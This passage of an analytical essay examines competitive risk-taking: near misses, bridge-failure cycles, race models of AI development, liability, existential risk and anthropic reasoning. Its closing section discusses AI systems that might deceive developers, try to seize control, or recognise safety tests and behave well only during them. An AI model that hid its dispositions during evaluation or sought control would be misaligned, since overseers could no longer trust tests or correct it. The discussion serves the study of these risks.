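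The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Engineers on complicated projects see many oddities that turn out to be harmless, and a programme that stopped for all of them would never fly. But this damage was in a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and the data needed to connect the damage with cold weather already existed.

### Near misses

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses "near miss" to mean a good outcome that depended on chance. A flight that lands safely with eroded seals can be one. Near misses could be the best evidence available to a firm with few accidents to learn from, provided it treats them as warnings.

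Suppose a fault in a machine leads to an accident one time in 20. The owner thinks it equally likely that faults occur in 2% of runs or in 20%, which makes the overall risk of an accident 0.55% per run. Then a fault occurs but causes no accident. A fault is ten times as likely if the rate is 20%, so the owner should raise the estimated risk to about 0.92%. An owner who notes only that the run ended well would lower the estimate slightly, to 0.548%.

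Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that people often count near misses as successes. Students and NASA staff rated a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose project had succeeded. In a second experiment, all participants saw the same data on failures, but those who also read about earlier near misses made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley argue that near misses make people feel safer even when the risk they calculate is the same.

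Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley and colleagues tested this with decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did more to protect themselves. The pattern held for people with different levels of expertise.

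Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, says that near misses are unequivocally much more likely to reassure people than to alarm them. But *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of farm safety, cites some research in which near misses made farmers more cautious and some in which they made farmers less cautious. Personality may explain some of the difference. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* reports a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that predicted how individuals would react to a near miss in an imagined disaster.

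When a valve closes as designed, operators have good reason to be reassured, because the valve has passed a test. It is a mistake to be equally reassured when an accident is avoided by luck. Competition encourages this mistake, because a firm that acts on a warning when its rivals do not falls behind them.

Staff on uncrewed NASA missions recorded near misses better, and used them more to improve operations, when leaders emphasised safety and the project's importance, according to a study of two decades of missions described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. NASA staff were reporting few near misses when Columbia made its last flight, so a fall in reports can mean that people have stopped reporting.

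### Do major bridges fail every thirty years?

If success slowly erodes caution and disaster restores it, large failures might come at fairly regular intervals. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker claimed to see this pattern in bridge collapses. Discover magazine lists their examples as the Dee bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in 1970. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years.

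Their explanation resembles Rasmussen's drift. Engineers are careful with a new type of bridge. As the type proves reliable, they build longer or more slender versions, trust their calculations more and allow smaller margins of safety, until one bridge fails in a way that the earlier ones did not because they were smaller or sturdier. Thirty years is also long enough for the engineers who remember the last disaster to retire.

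Gaps this regular would be surprising if these five were all the major collapses and had come at random. With an average gap of about 31 years, the chance that all four gaps would last between 28 and 33 years is about 1 in 75,000. But bridges fail much more often, so someone has to decide which failures count as major. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes an American database with many failures every year and a peak in 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded. If a collapse notable enough to include happens every five years on average, the chance of being able to pick out five with gaps like these, starting from a given collapse, is about 1 in 6.

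Sibly selected these failures because he was studying what happens when an existing design is stretched too far. A prediction is a better test of the cycle. The engineer Henry Petroski extended the cycle and forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically around 2000, as the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported. However, *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004) offered footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. The best known, London's Millennium Bridge, swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000 but did not collapse. After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range", but that bridge was a steel truss from the 1960s, not a cable-stayed bridge.

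A forecast is very hard to refute if a swaying footbridge or an ageing truss can count as confirming it. The thirty-year interval therefore has little support, although the shrinking margins behind individual collapses are better documented. If Sibly and Walker are right about those margins, bridge builders take more and more risk with each type of bridge until it fails, and may then do the same with the next type, rather than settling on one level of risk.

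## Losses that fall on everyone

When a bridge collapses, the people on it usually lose more than the firm that built it. In most of the growth models so far, a failure harms only the competitor that fails. Selection can work the same way when failures also harm others, so it is a poor guide to how much risk is safe.

### A hazard that cancels out

In the trade of small firms, a type that accepts a failure rate *q* grows at r(q) − q. Suppose some failures now destroy the whole trade, as when a fire in one workshop burns down the street. However large this shared hazard is, it lowers every type's expected growth equally, so the differences between types stay the same. With r(q) = 0.2√q, selection still favours the type that accepts a 1% failure rate. A firm that thinks only of itself chooses the same rate, because a fire in its own workshop ruins it whether or not the fire spreads.

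Suppose there are 50 firms, each with a 1% chance of failing in any period, and newcomers replace those that fail. If each failure has a 1% chance of destroying the whole trade, the trade has about a 39% chance of ending within 100 periods (1 − 0.9999^5,000).

If the firms could agree on one failure rate to maximise the expected size of the trade, they would also count the loss to the other 49 firms. Expected growth would be r(q) − 1.49q, which is highest when *q* is about 0.45%. The chance that the trade ends within 100 periods would fall to about 20%, and growth while it lasted would be 0.89% per period instead of 1%. Competition roughly doubles the chance that the trade ends within 100 periods, and adds about a tenth of a percentage point to growth per period while the trade lasts.

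A single firm can't fix this by being careful. If it lowers its rate to 0.45%, the chance of the trade ending falls only from 39.3% to 39.0%, and firms of its type fall behind the others. Selection could favour the lower rate if there were many separate trades, say in different towns, and survivors resettled the towns that had burned down. This can't happen in a single worldwide industry, because there is no separate trade to replace it.

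### Do reckless firms eliminate themselves?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that companies reckless enough to endanger everyone are also so incompetent that they fail before doing much harm. Their response appears in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Their examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX airliner crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. They argue that cutting corners often helps companies compete, and that both companies remain giants.

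Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million cars that turned on the full emissions controls only during laboratory tests, according to Skai's *«Dieselgate»: Η Volkswagen δικάζεται στο Παρίσι για το σκάνδαλο*. The company lost its chief executive over the scandal, which cost it more than €30 billion, or nearly three years of profit at the 2014 rate. Yet in 2016, the year after the scandal broke, Volkswagen sold more cars than any other manufacturer. In 2025 it sold 9 million vehicles and took in €321.9 billion, according to Il Messaggero's *Volkswagen Group*.

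Volkswagen's net profit fell to €6.9 billion in 2025, its lowest since 2016. *Volkswagen earmarks up to €10bn to cover job cuts* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the company has set aside up to €10 billion to pay for cutting about 60,000 jobs. Il Messaggero attributes the fall in profit to American tariffs and restructuring costs, so it is unlikely to be a delayed consequence of the company's cheating.

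Boeing lost more ground. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost the company about $20 billion. Boeing made a loss every year from 2019 to 2024, about $36 billion in all, though the pandemic, a strike and trouble in its defence business account for much of that. Its deliveries fell from 806 airliners in 2018 to 348 in 2024, while Airbus's fell only from 800 to 766. Boeing is still a very large company, but it is clearly a weaker competitor than before the crashes. It may have survived partly because airlines could not easily switch to Airbus, which had orders to fill for years ahead.

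Two survivors can't show that recklessness succeeds on average, and recklessness ruined Takata, a Japanese airbag maker. Around 2000, Takata began using ammonium nitrate, a cheap propellant that can become unstable after years of heat and humidity. Some airbags exploded and sprayed metal at drivers and passengers, killing more than 25 people in the United States. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud over falsified test data and went bankrupt in 2017, during the largest recall in car industry history.

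Takata took about 17 years to fail, and in that time it grew to supply roughly a fifth of the world's airbags. The New York Times reported in 2016 that a rival, Autoliv, had examined Takata's propellant and refused to use it, even though General Motors had threatened to take its business elsewhere unless Autoliv matched Takata's price. Takata's recklessness therefore helped it compete against a careful rival long before it ruined the company. Waiting for reckless firms to fail works as a safeguard only if everyone else can survive the harm those firms do first.

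### A race between skill and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster shared by all the teams.

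Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. But if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its project is also more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

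se/μ = 1/n,

so s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions and the chance is zero. A small μ is dangerous because the teams hardly differ in skill, so a little skipped safety can decide the race.

If all the teams know one another's skills, the most skilled team wins, but its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to about *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected result. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two results are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, and if the leader is any safer than that, the runner-up does better by overtaking. A smaller lead lowers this limit on the leader's safety, so the closest races are the most dangerous.

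When teams know only their own skill, a team with skill *x* chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

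Lower enmity always makes disaster less likely. More teams usually make it more likely, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, because they can't tell that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. Once teams know their own skill, telling them everyone else's can lower or raise the risk. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, sharing this information lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%.

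In the model, each team makes a single choice and cannot react to a rival's progress. A disaster harms every team. *To regulate or not*, a race model from 2019, instead places the risk of a setback only on the player who skips precautions, as the argument about acceptable risk does. It therefore better describes races where a failure harms only the team that caused it.

### Competitors who would perish too

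Competitors who would die in a disaster have their own reason to avoid it. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much they would gain from a shortcut. Suppose five firms each have a business worth $40 million and an equal chance of winning a prize of $60 million. Each firm's prospects are then worth $52 million on average.

A shortcut raises a firm's chance of the prize from 20% to 30% if nobody else takes it, but adds a chance *x* of a disaster that wipes out all five firms. The firm expects (1 − *x*) × $58 million with the shortcut and $52 million without it, so it does better to take the shortcut if *x* is below about 10.3%. If the other four take the shortcut and this firm refrains, its chance of the prize falls to 10%, so it does better to join them if *x* is below about 11.5%. The other four create the same danger whatever this firm does, so that danger doesn't affect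 its decision.

If *x* is 10%, all five firms take the shortcut. Each still has a 20% chance of the prize if they survive, but the chance of disaster is now 41%, and each firm's prospects are worth only about $31 million. If *x* is 11%, each firm takes the shortcut only if the others do. If *x* is 12%, no firm takes it, whatever the others do. Fear of perishing can therefore stop a firm from taking one very dangerous shortcut, yet allow five firms to each take a less dangerous one, even though the combined risk is far greater. The firms also ignore the people outside the race who would die with them.

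Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern when two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm that races increases its own profits at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a rate β. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, the outcomes are:

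| Risk of disaster | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not racing at all times |

For example, if α is 6% a year, β is 3% and *g* is one half, the two limits are 1.5% and 3% a year. At a risk of 1.4% a year, firms race, although racing gives them about an even chance of disaster within 50 years. They don't want an agreement to slow down, because racing together is worth more to each of them than holding back together. The middle range is wider when a rival's progress does more harm to a firm's profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted losses to society.

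Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do any intellectual work people can. Tan argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter rivals, because the loss lowers everyone's payoffs equally and cancels out. A worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which they deploy AGI at an expected loss.

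By contrast, Tan reports that *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the players in that paper choose whether to race at all, while Tan's are already racing and expect the other to continue. But Tan's result also requires that waiting leave a player in as much danger as deploying. In the example of the five firms, the danger from the others is the same whatever a firm does, but the firm can still avoid adding its own *x*, and it does so when *x* is large enough.

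### Restraint that depends on rivals

When *x* is 11%, building trust among the five firms matters more than changing their aims. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the international race to build superintelligent AI as a trust dilemma of this kind, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better to race even if it knew the other would stop.

A leader and a follower may also face different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. In between, each may pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. Lower rewards for winning make it easier for both to pause.

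Some experimental evidence suggests that followers take more risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponents' earlier actions, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This agrees with Liu's model, in which followers gamble. A laboratory race can't put anyone in real danger, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of falling behind than about the fear of dying.

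In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The risk it will accept therefore depends partly on how close its rivals are.

### Making firms pay for the damage

A firm that must compensate its victims has a reason to protect them. Suppose a shortcut saves a firm $10 million a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage to other people. If the firm must pay for all the damage, the shortcut costs it $20 million a year on average, so it refuses the shortcut.

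But a firm with assets of $500 million can't pay more than that. The shortcut then costs it only $5 million a year on average, and becomes profitable again. For a saving *B*, an accident probability *p*, damage *D* and assets *A*, the firm takes the shortcut if

B > p × min(D, A).

Damage beyond what a firm's assets can cover gives the firm no further reason to prevent an accident. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A firm can create the problem on purpose by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

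Takata agreed to pay $1 billion in penalties and compensation, but replacing its airbags cost roughly ten times as much, and carmakers bore most of that. Volkswagen could pay more than €30 billion because it was so large. Individual managers can pay far less. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026) reports that about €300 million of the damage from the emissions scandal was attributable to Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi. According to the article, he was to pay €4.1 million under a settlement that a court has now overturned.

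In the trade of 50 firms, liability after a failure has no effect, because a failed firm has nothing left to pay with. Charging firms in advance does work. If each firm pays 0.49*q* of its size per period, its type grows at r(q) − 1.49q, and selection favours the 0.45% failure rate that is best for the whole trade.

Compulsory insurance can act as such a charge. In the example of the $2 billion accident, an insurer would raise the premium by at least $20 million for a firm that took the shortcut. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm took the shortcut, since otherwise the premium is the same either way. Insurers also struggle to price disasters that have never happened, and they have limited assets themselves.

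Owners of American nuclear reactors must buy insurance and contribute to the cost of a serious accident at anyone else's reactor. These payments together cover up to about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the utilities also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the utilities as "hostages of each other." But most were regional monopolies at the time, so a careful utility did not lose customers to a careless one.

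Tan calculates that liability could stop a race between two players if it reached twice the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe, since both would suffer that loss. However, no court could collect after an existential disaster. Tan replies that developers can't know in advance whether a failure would be limited or existential, so fear of paying for a limited one would also deter them from risking an existential one. That is plausible, but a developer can lose at most everything it owns through liability, and it would lose that anyway if it died in the disaster.

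### Agreements between rivals

Rivals can also agree to make winning less important. A *windfall clause* is a promise to share very large profits with others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds one to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A team that expects a share of a rival's success has less reason to cut safety to win. If sharing reduced enmity from 1 to 0.5 in a race between five teams who did not know their skills, the chance of disaster in the table would fall from 60% to 20%.

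Limits on speed address the danger more directly, but they need to cover everyone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs during the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates from data. The labs can race, or follow a common rule that maximises their joint value:

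| What restrains the labs | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond each lab's own interest | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that slows down alone removes only the danger from its own research and falls behind in the competition for customers. If each lab took into account the full danger from its research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. Rivalry over the prize and the failure to count harm to others therefore reinforce each other. The common rule cuts the share of computing power that labs spend on advancing AI from 50% to 0.06%.

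In Gan's calculations, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Safety rules that don't limit speed can lose part of their effect because firms respond by going faster. If every lab in Gan's model must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs put all the rest into advancing AI. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4% if the labs also coordinated their speed. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls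 and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

Labs in Gan's model would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that information can increase danger, but the teams in their model learn only how skilled their rivals are and can't use that skill themselves. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some discoveries, which would restore part of the incentive to race.

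A firm must also be able to tell whether its rivals are keeping an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the risk is in the middle range, restraint may last only if firms detect a rival's secret development soon enough. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. Faster monitoring does not always help, because a firm that would quickly see its rival stop has a reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

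## Failures that cannot be repeated

A terminal failure removes three of the six premises behind the argument that competition leads rivals to an acceptable level of risk. The contest no longer repeats, nobody is left to see what went wrong, and there are no survivors or newcomers to replace the competitors that failed. The premises that favour risk-taking still hold, so competitors are under pressure to take more risk in every round and feel no pressure to take less until the failure happens.

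Suppose 100 firms use a practice that gives each an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure every year. The first failure comes after about a century on average. A private failure leaves 99 firms that can drop the practice, while a terminal one leaves none. The firms' records before the first failure are the same in both cases, so they can't learn from experience which kind they face. A constant risk, however small, eventually leads to ruin, so firms facing a terminal failure have to lower the risk before anything has gone wrong.

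### When the first error is the last trial

In 1980 the philosopher Robert Goodin used this kind of reasoning against nuclear power. He argued that trial and error suits technologies whose mistakes people can survive and correct, and he thought reactors did not qualify. The nuclear industry survived the later meltdowns at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and engineers learned from both. But the Chernobyl accident ended the town of Pripyat, whose nearly 50,000 residents left in 1986 and never moved back.

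Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, political scientists at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage without such mistakes. In 1991 they described American air traffic control, a large electricity grid and the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. The people running these systems tried to avoid errors altogether, because the next one might leave them no chance to try again. *Organizing for Reliability* explains that this interested researchers because theorists had assumed that organisations learn by trial and error, yet these groups worked under time pressure with dangerous equipment and, at their best, made almost no errors. The groups used different lines of authority for normal, busy and emergency conditions.

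They also looked for small errors. In one well-known case, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony.

A competitor would find this hard to copy. The carrier's crew could stop work to look for a tool without a rival taking the ship's place. The Navy also had many past errors to learn from. In 1954 alone, the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft. The Navy survived its early errors, so later crews could learn to avoid many of them.

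Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, extends the argument to humankind. He defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. Bostrom argues that people can't manage such a risk by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. They have to foresee new threats and pay for prevention. He adds that people's attitudes to danger come from long experience with wild animals, epidemics and wars, all of which left survivors, so their fear may be badly matched to threats that would leave none.

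Bostrom's earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some people had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not test this safely, so they relied on calculations and correctly concluded that the reaction would not sustain itself. In 1954, American scientists miscalculated the energy of a hydrogen bomb they were testing. They expected it to equal about 6 million tons of TNT, but it equaled 15 million because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, but the scientists survived and could find their mistake.

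In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that possible mistakes in an analysis matter a great deal when the estimated risk is very small. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a terminal failure at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, so refining the original estimate would hardly change the total.

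Burton writes in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* that people and other organisms learn how to learn, because solving some problems gives them habits that make similar problems easier. With existential risk, people need these habits without the trials that usually produce them. Burton also criticises Bostrom's sharp line between terminal catastrophes and all others. Treating a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't can draw attention away from the process leading up to it, where people might still intervene.

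### The cost of forbidding trials

In a 1988 book, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky rejected the demand for trials without error. He argued that if people may do nothing until they know how it will turn out, they can do nothing at all. Forbidding trials also keeps existing dangers in place, because people find safer methods by trying new ones. A country that refuses to build a reactor still needs electricity, and if it keeps a coal plant open instead, the air pollution will kill people. Wildavsky preferred many small trials by independent people, which can reveal a danger before it grows large. He also wanted societies to build the wealth and skills to recover from whatever they failed to foresee.

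His argument can hold even for a terminal risk. Suppose an island faces a 1% chance every year of a famine that would kill everyone. An irrigation dam would cut this to 0.2%, but building it carries a single 5% chance of a flood that would also kill everyone. The islanders have about a 61% chance of surviving the next 50 years without the dam and about an 86% chance with it. If they care only about the next six years, they should not build the dam, but over any longer period forbidding it is more dangerous.

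The argument fails if the islanders keep taking the same risk for other reasons. Suppose households compete for bigger harvests by building more dams, each with another 5% chance of a fatal flood and no further effect on famine. After 14 of these extra dams, the chance that the island has avoided a fatal flood is below one half. Unlike the first dam, which replaced a larger terminal risk with a smaller one, the later dams only add risk. Households still have a reason to build them, because the one with the newest dam has the best harvest.

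Wildavsky would presumably tell the islanders to start with a small dam, whose collapse would ruin only a field. That is good advice if small dams collapse for the same reasons as large ones.

### What survival shows about the danger

Humankind's past cannot contain a terminal failure, because nobody would have survived it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes the historical record misleading. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the catastrophes that people cannot find in their own past because no one would exist to find them.

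In their main example, a huge volcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Imagine 1,000 planets like this. About 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of these. The other 500 planets stay quiet. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. If *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* the chance of surviving one, this share is

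PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times as high as the survivors' histories suggest. The gap widens as *Q* falls. If nobody can survive an eruption, no surviving planet has one in its history, whatever the value of *P*. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in past frequencies as estimates of the probability of events that would certainly destroy humanity.

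Ćirković and colleagues use this against an argument that the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees made in 1983. In response to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, Hut and Rees pointed out that cosmic rays collide with even more energy, and that the Earth and Moon have survived them for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however dangerous the collisions were. They have more confidence in evidence that does not come from the Earth's survival. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about nearby stars.

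Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but denies that people should correct their estimates for it. He argues that people seldom survive for long on a planet where eruptions are both common and deadly, so those who have survived many periods have reason to think that eruptions are rare.

Suppose people have survived 22 periods, two of which had an eruption, an observed rate of 1 in 11. They know that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and they wonder whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2.

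| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 22 periods | 15% | 1 in 515,000 | 1 in 11, by about 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given that none was fatal | 1.9% | 28% | 1 in 2, by about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.28% | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 11, by about 5,200 to 1 |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among planets with survivors, we would expect two eruptions in 22 periods if the true chance were 1 in 2. But hardly any planets would have survivors in that case, which counts against 1 in 2 far more strongly than the match counts for it. Together, the two effects support a chance close to the observed rate. Thomas also explains the result by noting that, once people know there were two eruptions, the chance that neither was fatal is 1%, however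 likely eruptions are. They therefore learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen when they find out that both were survivable.

Thomas doubts that people on a planet that might have died should reason differently from outsiders. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would exist whatever happened here. The Martian could have found a fatal eruption in that history, and should estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence, except that the human knows "I am the human" and the Martian knows "I am the Martian". Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change the estimate.

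Thomas illustrates when survivorship bias matters. If a researcher goes looking for 100-year-olds who follow a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found some even if the diet had no effect. If the researcher instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reach 100, the evidence is strong. An investor who looks only at funds that are still open has the first kind of evidence.

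The disagreement is therefore about whether to take survival for granted before weighing the record. Ćirković and colleagues compare the records that survivors would see, while Thomas also counts how unlikely survival was. Thomas's answer depends on the contested premise that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to the known chances. Some philosophers start instead from an imagined position in which people don't yet know which observer they are. From there, the number of observers in each possible history can affect how likely that history seems.

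Thomas has the better case on the original claim. Someone who has pointed a revolver at their own head and pulled the trigger 20 times, spinning the cylinder each time, could never have observed their own death. They should still suspect that the gun is empty, because with one bullet in six chambers they had only about a 2.6% chance of surviving.

However, survival is the strongest evidence about dangers that have stayed the same for a long time. Thomas discusses an estimate of natural extinction risk based on the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. That record supports a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than one of 7 in 100,000. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and 81 years without a terminal nuclear war can't rule out a yearly risk of 3%. A technology that nobody has built yet has no survival record.

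### Learning from failures that people survive

Many dangers have milder versions. Small meteors hit the Earth more often than large ones, and Bostrom notes that they help researchers estimate how often a species-destroying impact would happen. He thinks, however, that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Milder versions may also teach people how to prevent the worst one. Households that clear land by burning learn from small fires that dry grass and wind are dangerous, but they cannot learn from small fires that a very large fire can create its own wind.

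People who work on advanced AI disagree about whether they will be able to learn from a failure and try again. In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the attempt to build superintelligent AI with space missions that nobody could repair. In 1982 engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the link they needed to correct the mistake, and they never regained contact. In 1993 NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes over 11 months in space. No test on the ground had fully reproduced those conditions.

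Yudkowsky argues that any method for controlling an AI able to kill everyone must come from experiments on AIs that can't, and that AIs may behave differently once they can. He does not claim that weaker systems teach nothing. But lending someone ten dollars does not show what they would do with a billion, because a thief can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing.

Critics of Yudkowsky's earlier writing put more weight on the experiments. The AI researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often went from saying that people must succeed on the first critical try to saying that they can't learn from earlier failures. Christiano expected experiments to teach a lot about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Sam Marks, another AI researcher, suggested that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers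 several chances to improve their methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith added that developers might learn from catching AI systems that try to seize control.

Neither side denies that one failure could be final or that earlier failures are informative. The crux is whether the lesser failures share causes with the terminal one. Let *R* be the chance of a terminal failure if nobody learns anything, *s* the share of this risk that comes from causes which also produce lesser failures, and *d* the share of that part which people manage to remove. The remaining risk is

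R(1 − sd).

If *R* is 20% and *s* is 90%, people who learn everything they can from lesser failures reduce the risk to 2%. If *s* is 50%, they can only reduce it to 10%.

If a weak system deceives clumsily, the same tendency would be dangerous in a stronger one, so the minor and serious failures would share a cause. Yudkowsky's thief is a cause that lesser failures might never reveal. Suppose that a harmless system always passes a safety test, while a system that would seize control if it could has a 20% chance of failing each test. If the tests are independent, the dangerous system passes ten of them only about 11% of the time, so ten passes are about nine times as likely from a harmless system. But if the dangerous system recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, even a thousand passes would not help distinguish it from a harmless one.

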